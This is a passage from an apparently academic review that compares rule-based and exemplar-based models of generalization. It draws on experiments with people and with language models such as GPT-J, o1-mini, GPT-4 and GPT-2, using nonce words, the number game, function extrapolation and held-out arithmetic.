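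The kind of alteration also matters. A single changed name or number could easily be a slip, but hardly anybody would type by accident that the doors are glass and the contestant can see the car. If a model still recommends switching, memory of the original puzzle explains the answer better than an assumption that the user made a typing error. Such items only work while they are new, because once people have published the glass-door version with its answer, a model can get "stay" from memory too.

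## Fitting exemplar and rule models to language models' answers

Experimenters can also make up words so that the answers can't have been memorized. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Most of the children said "wugs". They couldn't have been repeating a plural they had heard, because Berko had invented the word.

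Nonce items like this one rule out verbatim lookup, but they don't separate rules from exemplar generalization. A child could say "wugs" by adding s to a noun, or because "wug" sounds like "bug", "mug" and "rug". To tell these apart, researchers train a rule model and an exemplar model on the words the learner has encountered. They then test both on the same nonce words and count how often each model's answer matches the learner's. The count is informative only where the two models disagree, so this method needs a part of the language in which similar words behave differently.

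When asked to inflect an invented word, language models sometimes return the form of a common real word instead. *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark for modern Greek, uses rare real words for this reason. Experimenters can also avoid this problem by making the model choose between two forms of the invented word.

### Invented past tenses

English verbs suit the method because an invented verb such as "spling" could become "splinged", "splang" or "splung". Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, defended a mixed theory in which people form irregular past tenses by analogy with similar verbs and regular ones by a single default rule. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, compared this theory with a purely rule-based model and a purely exemplar-based one. The rule-based model, their own Minimal Generalization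 Learner, has many rules and scores each for reliability. The exemplar model was adapted from the GCM.

Albright and Hayes asked people to rate past tenses of made-up verbs. The ratings depended on the sound of the verb even for regular forms, which a single default rule can't explain. The exemplar model missed patterns that depend on an abstract property of the verbs, and it sometimes favored an implausible past tense because one known verb was very similar to the made-up one. Albright and Hayes concluded that people use many graded rules.

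Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy*, tested the same two models on people's choices for 256 invented verbs and found that neither was clearly better. For "splive", people chose "splived" over "splove" 42% of the time, while the exemplar model gave "splived" a score of 0.57 and the rule model gave it 0.73. Across all the verbs, the researchers measured how often each model gave a higher score to a verb that somebody made regular than to one that somebody made irregular. The rule model scored 0.59 and the exemplar model 0.58, where chance is 0.5. Each model also explained some of the variation that the other missed.

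Other participants played a word-matching game with an automated partner that favored certain past-tense forms, then chose forms for additional invented verbs. Adding the partner's verbs to the exemplar model's memory raised its score on these later choices from 0.60 to 0.68, while adding them to the rule model's training data raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.63. Combining the original rules with the updated exemplars gave the best prediction, so using only the better model would have missed part of what people were doing.

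### GPT-J's choice between -ity and -ness

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights. They chose it because its training text, the Pile, is public, so the cognitive models could learn from the same words as the language model.

The task was to turn an adjective into a noun by adding *-ity* or *-ness*, as in "sensitivity" or "sensitiveness". Adjectives that end in *-able* mostly take *-ity*, and those in *-ish* take *-ness*. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 nonce adjectives for each of these four endings, and checked that neither the adjectives nor their two possible nouns occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they recorded which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability. They averaged the results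 over 12 prompts, some of which asked for a noun while others gave only the adjective and an arrow.

The exemplar model was the GCM and the rule model was the Minimal Generalization Learner. Each had one version that counted word types, so every distinct word counted once, and another that counted word tokens, so a word that occurred 1,000 times counted 1,000 times. A token here is one occurrence of a word, not one of the word pieces that a language model processes. The table shows how often each version chose the same noun as GPT-J.

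| Ending | Nonce example | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't distinguish the models, because all four versions always predict *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*. On both variable endings, the exemplar model that counts tokens matched GPT-J's answers most closely.

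The models differ on which noun they form from the nonce adjective "pepulative". The rule model's most reliable applicable rule adds *-ity* after *-tive*, so both of its versions choose "pepulativity". Most of the similar words that the exemplar model has stored also take *-ity*. Among adjectives in *-lative*, 88 of the nouns in the Pile end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, so the exemplar model that counts types chooses *-ity* too. But "manipulative" is one of the closest words to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". Words like this one outweigh the rest when the exemplar model counts every occurrence, so that version chooses *-ness*, as GPT-J did.

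### What the margins support

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J cannot be forming all these nouns by rule. The margins are small for such a strong conclusion. On *-ive*, the best exemplar model beat the best rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or 1.3 adjectives out of 50 for a typical prompt, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On *-ous*, the difference was 4.6 points, or 2.3 adjectives, and was significant.

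The exemplar model's advantage also depends entirely on counting tokens. If both models count types, the rule model matches GPT-J better on both variable endings, by 3.6 and 4.7 points. So the experiment favors similarity weighted by how often each word occurs, but it doesn't show that similarity to stored words generally predicts GPT-J better than rules do.

Rule and exemplar models agreed on only 54% of the *-ive* and *-ous* adjectives. Whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them matched GPT-J, because there are only two possible answers. If the 54% figure applies to the two versions that count tokens, the scores in the table imply that the exemplar model matched GPT-J on about 56% of the disputed words and the rule model on the other 44%. Even where the two models agreed, GPT-J gave the other answer about one time in five.

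Some of the mismatch may arise because GPT-J's answer can change with the prompt, while each cognitive model gives only one answer per adjective. Even a perfect model of GPT-J's average behavior would therefore match less than 100% of its answers. But prompt variation probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch. For adjectives in *-able*, GPT-J chose *-ness* in about 11% of cases, and none of the four versions predicted any of them. Under one prompt, it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although the Pile contains no nouns in *-ishity*.

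A richer rule model might close the gap. The Minimal Generalization Learner uses only the single most reliable rule that applies to a word, and its rules refer only to sounds, while GPT-J reads written pieces of words and has information about their meanings. A richer version could combine the predictions of several rules, or add rules about spelling or meaning. The exemplar model also compares only sounds, so adding spelling or meaning could improve it too. Hofmann and colleagues didn't fit a mixture of the two models, which worked best for people in Rácz and colleagues' experiment. A model-recovery test with simulated rule users would also help.

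### Common and rare words that GPT-J has seen

GPT-J might still use a rule for the regular endings and similarity for the variable ones, much as Prasada and Pinker proposed for people. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took 48,995 real adjectives with ten different endings from the Pile. GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time. Agreement ranged from 78.8% for *-ous* to 99.9% for *-less*. It was 84.2% even for *-ive*, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun, so GPT-J must have retained a good deal about individual words.

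They then looked at adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured GPT-J's confidence by how much more probable it made that noun than the missing one. If GPT-J forms the nouns by a rule and doesn't store them, it should be equally confident about common and rare ones. But for all ten endings and all 12 prompts, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times than about those that occur at most 10 times. The increase was smallest for the most regular endings, as an exemplar model predicts, because a word's own frequency adds little when its neighbors all take *-ness*. Differences in how mixed the endings were accounted for 75% of the variation in the size of the increase.

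This is good evidence against a learner that uses rules and stores none of the words they produce, but weaker evidence about how GPT-J handles new words. Someone who has read "selfishness" a thousand times may remember it as a word and still apply a rule to "friquish". People seem to store regular forms too, since they process common regular past tenses faster than rare ones. And training rewards a language model for making common words more probable, however it handles new ones. RULEX, the model of rules plus remembered exceptions, would need only a small change to behave like this. It would have to remember some of the items that follow its rule as well as the exceptions.

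*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) cites Hofmann and colleagues' work to support the view that language depends on constructions. These are learned pairings of form and function, often with slots that accept only certain kinds of words. But a slot with strict conditions is more abstract than the words that fill it, so it would still be a rule by Hahn and Chater's definition. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "rule" should refer only to a few general patterns that apply regardless of context.

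### Counting words once or every time

People appear to count types. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for the same nonce adjectives, and 11 of them judged each adjective. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority.

| | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, types | 76% | 64% |
| Rules, types | 72% | 56% |
| Exemplars, tokens | 70% | 52% |
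| Rules, tokens | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-J | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

Counting types, meaning each distinct word once, improved both kinds of model. Hofmann and colleagues think people count 1,544 occurrences of "manipulativeness" as one word, while GPT-J treats them as 1,544 pieces of evidence. They think this is why GPT-J and GPT-4 both did worse than the much simpler type-based exemplar model. They describe GPT-4 as even less human-like than GPT-J.

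The human majorities are an unreliable standard, though. In the preprint, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) report that agreement among participants was 0.90 for *-ish* but only 0.10 for *-ive* and 0.05 for *-ous*, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For many adjectives, a different group of 11 people could easily have produced the opposite majority. GPT-4's 40% means it matched 20 of 50 majorities, and random guessing would do that badly about one time in ten. So the ranking of GPT-4 below GPT-J could easily be due to chance.

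Rare English words give better evidence for the difference between types and tokens. "Precancellation" feels familiar to people because they know its parts. In a set of 2,835 rare words, people rated the 1,005 that divide into known parts as more familiar than the rest, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. Across the full set of 19,320 words, frequency in the Pile explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings. Probability and familiarity aren't quite the same measure, because a model can identify a rare word's parts and still correctly assign the word a low probability.

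### Whether the result holds for newer models

GPT-J is more than five years old and tiny by current standards, and Hofmann and colleagues' results for GPT-4 are mixed. The exemplar model that counts tokens was again the closest match, agreeing with GPT-4 on 80% of the *-ous* adjectives but only 50% of the *-ive* ones, which is no better than guessing. The best rule model agreed on 76% and 48%. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4's training data, so the cognitive models had to learn from the Pile instead, and a poor fit could just mean that the Pile was the wrong training text.

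Evidence from other constructions is mixed. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) introduced a new verb, "blorked", in active sentences and tested whether people and language models would extend it to the passive. People almost always did, even with no clue to what the verb meant. The language models did worse on passive sentences than on active ones. Some succeeded when the context made it easy to compare "blorked" with an existing verb, such as "drink", which suggests that they rely partly on similar known verbs.

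*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found more rule-like behavior when Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 chose between "a" and "an". The experimenters constructed 500 internal representations that matched no real word, and shifted them from encoding an initial consonant sound to encoding an initial vowel sound. The models' top choice switched sharply from "a" to "an". But this choice is about as regular as adding *-ness* to adjectives that end in *-ish*, and an exemplar model that attends only to the first sound would make the same switch.

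### The number game

GPT-J had learned about *-ity* and *-ness* in training. A language model's answers can look quite different when it has to work out a concept from examples in the prompt. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game. In this game, a player sees up to four numbers that belong to an unknown concept and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 also belong. If the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, the concept might be even numbers or small numbers. Bazigaran and Sohn gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples and asked about all 100 numbers for each set. They repeated this ten times and compared the model's answers with existing data from people.

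They analyzed the answers with a Bayesian model, which starts with many possible concepts and weighs them by how well they explain the examples. Some concepts are mathematical rules, such as primes or multiples of 5. Others are intervals, such as 20 to 30, and these are meant to capture similarity, since nearby numbers share more intervals. The model assumes that the examples come at random from the concept, so n examples have a probability of

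P(examples | concept) = 1 / (size of concept)ⁿ

if they all fit it, and 0 otherwise. If the examples are 2 and 8, "even numbers" has 50 members and gives 1/2,500, while "powers of two from 2 to 64" has six and gives 1/36. The examples therefore favor powers of two by a factor of about 69. The model multiplies this by the concept's prior probability, which depends on a rule bias λ. When λ is 1, only rules are possible, and when it is 0, only intervals are.

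The best-fitting rule bias was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. When people saw two numbers close together, they also accepted nearby numbers, with a probability that fell gradually with distance. o1-mini did not show this gradual decline. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that the model relies more on mathematical rules than people do.

The fitted rule bias warrants some caution because people's value was already high and the Bayesian model described o1-mini's answers much less well than people's. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones, the gap between the best-fitting model and the answers was 0.30 for people and 0.49 for o1-mini. A version that ignores prior probabilities and picks the concept that makes the examples most probable did better for o1-mini, at 0.42, but much worse for people, at 0.66.

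That version fits partly because of how o1-mini responded to a single example. Shown only the number 10, people accepted some nearby numbers and some related by a rule, but o1-mini accepted little besides 10. The concept that makes the example most probable is the smallest one that contains it, which is the interval containing only 10. Accepting only the number in the prompt is closer to verbatim lookup, or to a cautious reading of the question, and is neither rule use nor exemplar generalization.

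"Similarity" also means something different here than in the GCM. Hahn and Chater would call an interval such as 20 to 30 a rule, because it is a strict condition that covers many numbers. The gradient appears only when the model averages over many intervals. The human data are also averages, over at least nine people for each set, so the same gradient would appear if each person had a different sharp cutoff in mind. Among the language models, only o1-mini behaved this systematically. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, and Llama 3 8B sometimes accepted nearly every number or none at all.

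### Learning what "wudsy" means

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested more complicated concepts. The learner has to work out which objects an invented adjective such as "wudsy" applies to. The objects vary in size, color and shape, with three values each. The learner sees a set of one to five objects, says which are wudsy, and is then told the right answers. This repeats for 25 sets, or about 75 objects in all. The language models received the objects as text, with the correct labels for all earlier sets in the prompt.

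In 34 of the 112 rules, the label depends only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". In the other 78, it also depends on the rest of the set, as in "the only medium-sized object". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

| | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
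| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

High accuracy on the simpler rules is weak evidence that a model learned them, because memorizing each object's label works almost as well. The objects come in three sizes, three colors and three shapes, which makes only 27 kinds. If the experimenters drew objects evenly from these, about nine in ten of those in the last quarter had already appeared in the prompt with the correct label. A learner that remembered those labels and guessed the rest would be right about 95% of the time. GPT-4 and Gemma did only slightly better than that. Memorizing labels doesn't work for the other 78 rules, because the same object can be wudsy in one set and not in the next. The language models did much worse on those rules, and so did people.

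Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labeling each set. For the simpler concepts, its labels followed the stated rule 96.3% of the time, though it may not use that rule when it isn't asked to state one. The stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of those concepts. For the harder concepts, GPT-4 tended to list descriptions of earlier wudsy objects. When the true rule was "same color as another object", its final version was roughly "a large circle, a medium triangle, or a small circle that isn't green". Such a list has the form of a rule, but it becomes more like a store of past examples as it gets longer.

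In another experiment, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma further on people's answers, so that it would reproduce their mistakes too. It then explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than a Bayesian model that searches through logical rules. Training on correct answers instead made Gemma more accurate, but it then explained only 57.6%. The advantage carried over to 20 rules that Loo and colleagues had left out of the training, as long as these used the same logical ingredients as the others. This suggests that Gemma had learned something more general than a separate trick for each rule, though the advantage didn't carry over to concepts about which color is in the majority. Loo and colleagues didn't fit an exemplar model to any of the language models' answers, so the experiments don't show that one would have done worse.

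### Comparing words in training with concepts in the prompt

Chan and colleagues' partial-exposure results are consistent with language models using rules for what they find in the prompt, but not with their using exemplars for what they learned in training. This is because the transformers that Chan and colleagues trained from scratch also generalized mostly by rule from their weights.

The experiments also differ in too many other ways. GPT-J predicts text and has had no post-training, while o1-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers. English has no exact rule for choosing between "pepulativity" and "pepulativeness", so a learner that follows the evidence has to give graded answers. Most number game concepts and all the wudsy concepts do come from an exact rule, and the instructions for those tasks also encourage the model to look for one. Each group of researchers fitted different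 cognitive models, so a preference for rules in the number game isn't the same measurement as a match with the Minimal Generalization Learner.

A fairer comparison would use one language model and one invented set of suffixes. Researchers would put the word pairs in the prompt in half the runs and train the model on them in the other half. They could vary how many times each pair is repeated, include both regular and variable endings, and fit the same rule, exemplar and mixed models to both sets of answers.

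## Extrapolation, removed training cases and changed symbols

A learner can't look up an exact match for an invented word, but it can still draw on many similar words, since "wug" rhymes with "bug". Researchers have therefore tried to take away the similar examples too, by asking for answers outside the range of the training examples, deleting a whole group of similar examples from training, or changing the symbols so that new items no longer look like old ones. Psychologists tried all three methods on people before other researchers applied them to language models.

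### Answers beyond the trained range

Most categorization experiments offer only a few labels, so participants have already seen every possible answer during training. In function learning, people learn how one quantity depends on another, and a new item can require an answer that no training item had. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught 108 students how much arousal different amounts of an unknown substance cause. A bar showed the amount on a scale from 0 to 100. The student predicted the arousal by filling in a second bar, scaled from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the right answer. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. The test gave no feedback and included amounts from the whole scale.

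For one group, the correct answer was y = 2.2x + 30. Suppose a learner has stored five (x, y) pairs that fit this function: (30, 96), (40, 118), (50, 140), (60, 162) and (70, 184). The table compares three ways of answering. The weighted average uses the GCM's similarity formula, exp(−c·d), with c = 0.1. The linear network is explained below.

| Amount | Correct answer | Nearest stored answer | Average weighted by similarity | Linear network |
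|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (studied) | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 90 (new) | 228 | 184 | 172 | 228 |
| 100 (new) | 250 | 184 | 172 | 250 |

An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no value of c would raise the exemplar learner's answer above 184. The weighted average is the same for 90 and 100 because each unit above 70 shrinks all five similarities by the same factor.

The students' answers went well beyond those they had seen in training, and in the right direction. This held for a linear, an exponential and a quadratic function, and the number of different amounts in training (8, 20 or 50) made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, students who hadn't been told that the two quantities were related did much the same. These results exclude an exemplar model that can only repeat or average stored answers. DeLosh and colleagues also tested an extension of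 Kruschke's ALCOVE that lets activation spread to neighboring answers. Its answers went slightly beyond the trained range, but not nearly as far as people's did.

### Extrapolating without a rule

Hahn and Chater accept this as strong evidence against similarity to stored examples, but not as evidence for rules. They point out that a very simple network can extrapolate too. Suppose the network computes w·x + b and adjusts w and b after each error. Training on the five pairs brings w to 2.2 and b to 30, so the network answers 228 for an amount of 90. It has no stored pairs to compare with the new amount, and it doesn't check whether the amount meets a stored condition.

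The students didn't behave as if they had learned a single rule either. Someone who had learned the linear rule, to multiply by 2.2 and add 30, should have been equally accurate everywhere. The students' answers were off by an average of 2.4 units at the end of training and 3.2 units for new amounts inside the trained range. Outside that range, their answers were too low for the linear function and too high for the other two. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes the underestimation of linear functions as well established.

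DeLosh and colleagues compared four models, and a hybrid called EXAM came closest to people's answers. It stores examples and extrapolates from them along a straight line. For an amount of 90, EXAM retrieves the closest stored pair (70 and 184) and the next one (60 and 162). The slope between them is 22/10 = 2.2, so it predicts 184 + 2.2 × 20 = 228. If it has learned the pairs at the ends of the range less thoroughly than the others, the slope is too shallow and the prediction too low, as people's answers were. EXAM fitted less well at the low end of the linear function. McDaniel and Busemeyer later tested it against expanded rule-based and associative models in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* (2005), and again favored EXAM.

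Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic function, 29 extrapolated at both ends of the scale, five only at the low end and two at neither. The last two students repeated answers from training, as an exemplar model predicts. All three groups gave similar answers inside the trained range, so only the extrapolation test revealed the difference.

Later researchers have used this difference to sort people into rule learners and exemplar learners. In the task that *Individual Differences in Student Learning* describes, participants imagine that NASA has hired them to study an organism on Mars. They learn how much of one invented element the organism releases after absorbing a given amount of another. The relation forms a V or an upside-down V, and training covers only the part around the tip of the V.

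*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* reports that with the upright V, everyone could answer for new amounts within the range, but only some people continued the V upward outside it. In the article's own experiment, people did five learning tasks and three tests of working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. Their strategies were fairly consistent across the learning tasks and unrelated to working memory. In earlier studies it reviews, rule learners also did better on university exam questions that applied familiar material to new cases. But some people change strategy partway through a task. A flat answer outside the range also isn't proof of exemplar learning, since a person might have noticed the V and assumed it levels off.

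### Problems longer than those in training

For a language model, the trained range is harder to establish. Even if a prompt contains only small numbers, the model's training text contained numbers of all sizes. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model was given two points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) function and had to predict its value at much larger inputs. It correctly predicted values close to zero for all three functions tested, so it wasn't simply continuing the trend between the two points, as EXAM would. But it may have learned how bell curves behave from many examples in training, so it could still have relied on similarity to those examples.

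Researchers have more control when they train the model themselves and then test it on longer problems. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this with addition in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on sums of numbers with one to five digits. One version of the training data gave only the answers. Another added a "scratchpad" that worked through each sum digit by digit. A third put a short program for column addition in the prompt and trained the model to quote and follow the relevant line at every step.

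Llama 2 7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right with the written program and less than 40% with the scratchpad. GPT-3.5, trained on only 100 examples with the program, got over 95% of twelve-digit sums right.

A model that passes this test can't be looking up whole sums. But column addition repeats the same few steps however long the numbers are, so a model could pass by retrieving the most similar step from training each time. The models were also given the rule, so their success shows that training can teach a model to follow a written rule, but not that it would work out the rule from examples.

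A failure is also hard to interpret, because small errors accumulate. If errors are independent, 91.1% accuracy on nine-digit sums requires about 99% accuracy per digit, and 40% requires about 90%. Hu and colleagues found that models with the program always chose the right line to follow but sometimes carried it out wrongly, for example by deleting two digits from the end of a list instead of one. Gray (2026) adds in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* that failures on longer inputs may come from the way a transformer represents positions in a text. A failure therefore shows that the model doesn't apply a rule perfectly at every length, but it may still be applying one unreliably.

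More recent evidence also suggests that models can join familiar steps into longer sequences. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), transformers succeeded on longer causal chains than any they had trained on. In training, neighboring links had always appeared one after the other. The models had trouble when the experimenters left out intermediate links, so that a chain from A to B to C went straight from A to C, even with up to four worked examples of such gaps in the prompt. Memory for whole chains can't explain the success on longer ones, but the trouble with gaps suggests that the models still depended on having seen each individual link.

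These experiments used models from 2023 or small models trained for the purpose, so the percentages don't indicate what current models can do. Outsiders can't properly test extrapolation on most commercial models, because only the developer knows the longest sum or argument in the training data.

### A hole in the addition table

An experimenter can also leave out examples from the middle of the range. Koh and Meyer did this in *Induction of Continuous Stimulus-Response Relations*. Six students saw two bars on a screen and pressed a key twice so that the time between presses matched the distance between the bars. They got feedback on distances up to 8 millimeters and from 41.9 to 75 millimeters, but not on four distances in between.

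For a distance of 13.1 millimeters, the correct interval was 601 milliseconds, while the nearest practiced distance had an interval of 512. For each of three functions, the students were about as accurate on the distances without feedback as on the others, which is evidence against the idea that they copied the nearest answer. Averaging stored answers works better here than in extrapolation, because the correct interval lies between the practiced intervals on either side of the gap, 512 and 882 milliseconds. Hahn and Chater cite later work by Koh and Meyer as evidence of extrapolation, but *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, lists it under interpolation, answering within the trained range.

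Hu and colleagues did much the same to language models. They took the roughly 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, removed all 441 in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. They then tested it on the missing sums. They repeated this with four other tasks:

- addition in which the answer is the remainder after dividing by 113
- addition in base 9
- the formula a + 2b + 3
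- word problems about how many chickens and rabbits have a given number of heads and legs

When Hu and colleagues removed 30% of the problems from the training data at random, GPT-2 got all the missing ones right in every task. When they removed a square block instead, it did well near the edges and failed in the middle, which left a hole on a plot of accuracy against the two numbers. The hole appeared wherever they put the block, and in the larger models GPT-2-medium, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. It persisted when they extended the range of numbers to 200 or 500 and enlarged the block in proportion. But when they reduced the block from 20 numbers wide to 10, GPT-2 answered every missing sum correctly.

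Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers do arithmetic by "case-based reasoning". Under their behavioral definition, a model reasons from cases if removing similar problems from training lowers its accuracy. They say they don't mean that the model searches a store of past problems. The term is broader than exemplar generalization because a model can qualify without comparing new problems with past ones.

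### What else the hole removes

The test would be unfair if the missing block contained information that a learner needs to find the rule. For ordinary addition, the remaining sums contain enough. Training still includes 50 + 30 = 80, 30 + 50 = 80 and 30 + 30 = 60. If each number always contributes the same amount to the total, then

50 + 50 = 80 + 80 − 60 = 100

Yet the training data don't establish that numbers contribute the same amount everywhere. A rule that works outside the block but gives different answers inside it fits the data equally well. People who already know how to add will prefer the simpler rule, but GPT-2 may not have preferred it.

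Failure in the hole therefore excludes a learner that applies the general rule for addition everywhere, but it doesn't show that the learner compares examples. Success doesn't prove that the learner has a rule either, because the simple linear network from the function-learning example, given a second input, would get every case in the hole right.

The scratchpad version has a more serious problem. Training GPT-2 to write out each step changed the hole into two triangles. GPT-2 failed on sums like 47 + 48, in the smaller triangle, but got sums like 42 + 43, outside both triangles, right. Adding 47 and 48 requires carrying 1 and then adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and the missing block contained every sum with that step. Adding 42 and 43 requires only 4 + 4 without a carry, which GPT-2 had seen many times in the units column.

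Hu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model relies on cases. But they also say that a rule-based learner must memorize basic steps such as single-digit sums, and that the training data must cover those steps. By that standard, the failure on 47 + 48 is compatible with a learner that uses column addition as a rule but has a gap in the single-digit sums it memorized. The failure does count against the idea that GPT-2 understood addition well enough to fill the gap. An experimenter could test whether the gap explains the failure by adding sums like 347 + 248, which contain the missing step, to the training data while still leaving out the block.

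Leaving an entire rule out of training makes failure even harder to interpret. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) did this with an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes by working out its rules. Models did well on familiar rules and much worse on new combinations. The study attributes the gap to memorized patterns, but a model that reasons by rules could also fail if it had never learned the rule it needed.

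### When all the neighbors give the wrong answer

A removed case is more informative if its neighbors all have a different answer from its own. Conaway and Kurtz (2016), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, tested such a case on students, using squares that varied in size and shade. In one version of the task, category A would contain small dark squares and large light ones, and category B only small light ones. The students never saw large dark squares in training.

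Large dark squares are closer to the examples of category A, so the GCM assigns them to A or, at extreme settings, rates both categories equally likely. Of 30 students, 20 called most of them A, but nine called most of them B. Those nine may have noticed that size and shade are related one way in category A and the opposite way in category B. Conaway and Kurtz favor a network that predicts both kinds of answer. It learns to reconstruct the features of each category's members instead of comparing new items with stored points. The nine students' answers are evidence against ordinary exemplar models but don't show that those students used a rule. The other 20 could also have used one, since a single diagonal line separates the training examples and puts the large dark squares in category A.

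Gray found an even stricter version of this test for transformers. The task is to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes from one step to the next. A digit becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible three-digit patterns. Suppose the training data never includes what the middle digit of 110 becomes. The answer is 0, because 110 contains two ones, but the three most similar patterns, 010, 100 and 111, all lead to 1.

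The GCM can't get this right with any settings. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the factors by which a mismatch in the first, second or third digit reduces similarity. Subtracting the total similarity to patterns that lead to 0 from the total similarity to patterns that lead to 1 gives

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₁s₂s₃ − s₁s₂ − s₁s₃ − s₂s₃ = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)

Each factor is greater than 0 and at most 1, so the result is always positive and the GCM always favors the wrong answer. Changing the attention weights or the sensitivity only changes how strongly it does so. Gray proves similar results for several other methods that rely on similarity.

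Gray trained small transformers to predict four steps in a row and never scored them on what directly follows the missing pattern. Training still gave indirect evidence of the missing answer, because a wrong guess there leads to wrong digits in later steps, which the training did score. Gray also checked that the remaining data contained enough information to determine the answer. Two steps of the sequence determine it completely, though one step does not.

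In the first experiment, 8 of 80 training runs recovered the missing answer. In longer runs with patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 recovered it. On a related rule, transformers trained on only one step at a time did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

These results show that transformers can generalize by means other than the similarity of their inputs. Gray also examined two of the successful networks and confirmed that they compute the correct function for every pattern, though this doesn't mean they store the rule and look it up. Gray leaves open how often large language models learn this way from ordinary text. The low success rate in the shorter runs shows that a transformer may fail to find a rule that its training data fully determine.

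### The same pattern in new letters

Changing the symbols removes surface similarity but keeps the structure. Psychologists have studied this with artificial grammars, which are rules for which letters can follow which. People first memorize strings that follow a grammar, without being told that there is one. The experimenters then tell them that the strings followed rules, and ask them to judge whether new strings follow the same rules. People do better than chance, though they usually can't state the rules.

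People who classify new strings better than chance may not have learned the grammar, because new grammatical strings tend to look like the memorized ones. The transfer version of the experiment therefore uses different letters in the new strings. Hahn and Chater report that people still do better than chance, usually by a small margin.

Suppose somebody has memorized MXXVM and now sees BDDKB. The strings have no letters in common, so a letter-by-letter comparison finds no similarity. On the rule account, the person has learned something about the grammar that doesn't depend on particular letters, such as "a doubled letter can follow the first letter", and BDDKB fits that rule.

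Exemplar theories can explain the result in two ways. The person might have stored MXXVM as a pattern of repetitions, 1-2-2-3-1, which BDDKB matches exactly. BDKKB has the pattern 1-2-3-3-1 and matches in only four of the five places. Or the person might have stored the original letters and noticed during the test that B could stand for M, D for X and K for V. The psychologists Lee Brooks and John Vokey proposed this second explanation, called abstract analogy, in 1991. Researchers disagree about whether analogy is a kind of similarity or something else.

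Martin Redington and Nick Chater showed in 1996 that models of this kind can match or outperform people without using any rules. Another group reproduced the effect with a neural network that doesn't seem to compare new strings with stored ones. So above-chance transfer excludes only learners that depend on the particular letters. It doesn't show whether people learned a grammar, stored patterns or used analogy. Chance performance is only a little more informative. It excludes letter-independent knowledge that people can apply to the new letters, but they might still have learned a rule about the original ones.

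### Changed number bases and names

Researchers test language models by changing the conventions of a familiar task. Hu and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which language models did much worse on these "counterfactual" versions than on the usual ones. The experimenters worried that the models were reciting common cases from their training text.

Addition in base 9 is an example of this test, and its results are hard to interpret. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10.

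| Sum | Usual answer (base 10) | Answer in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 |
| 27 + 36 | 63 | 64 |

The second sum is a critical item because memory of ordinary arithmetic gives a different answer from the stated rule. In base 9, 7 and 6 make one nine and four ones, so the correct answer is 64. A model that answers 63 has probably added in base 10, while one that answers 65 has more likely made a slip in the calculation. Scoring both only as errors would hide this difference.

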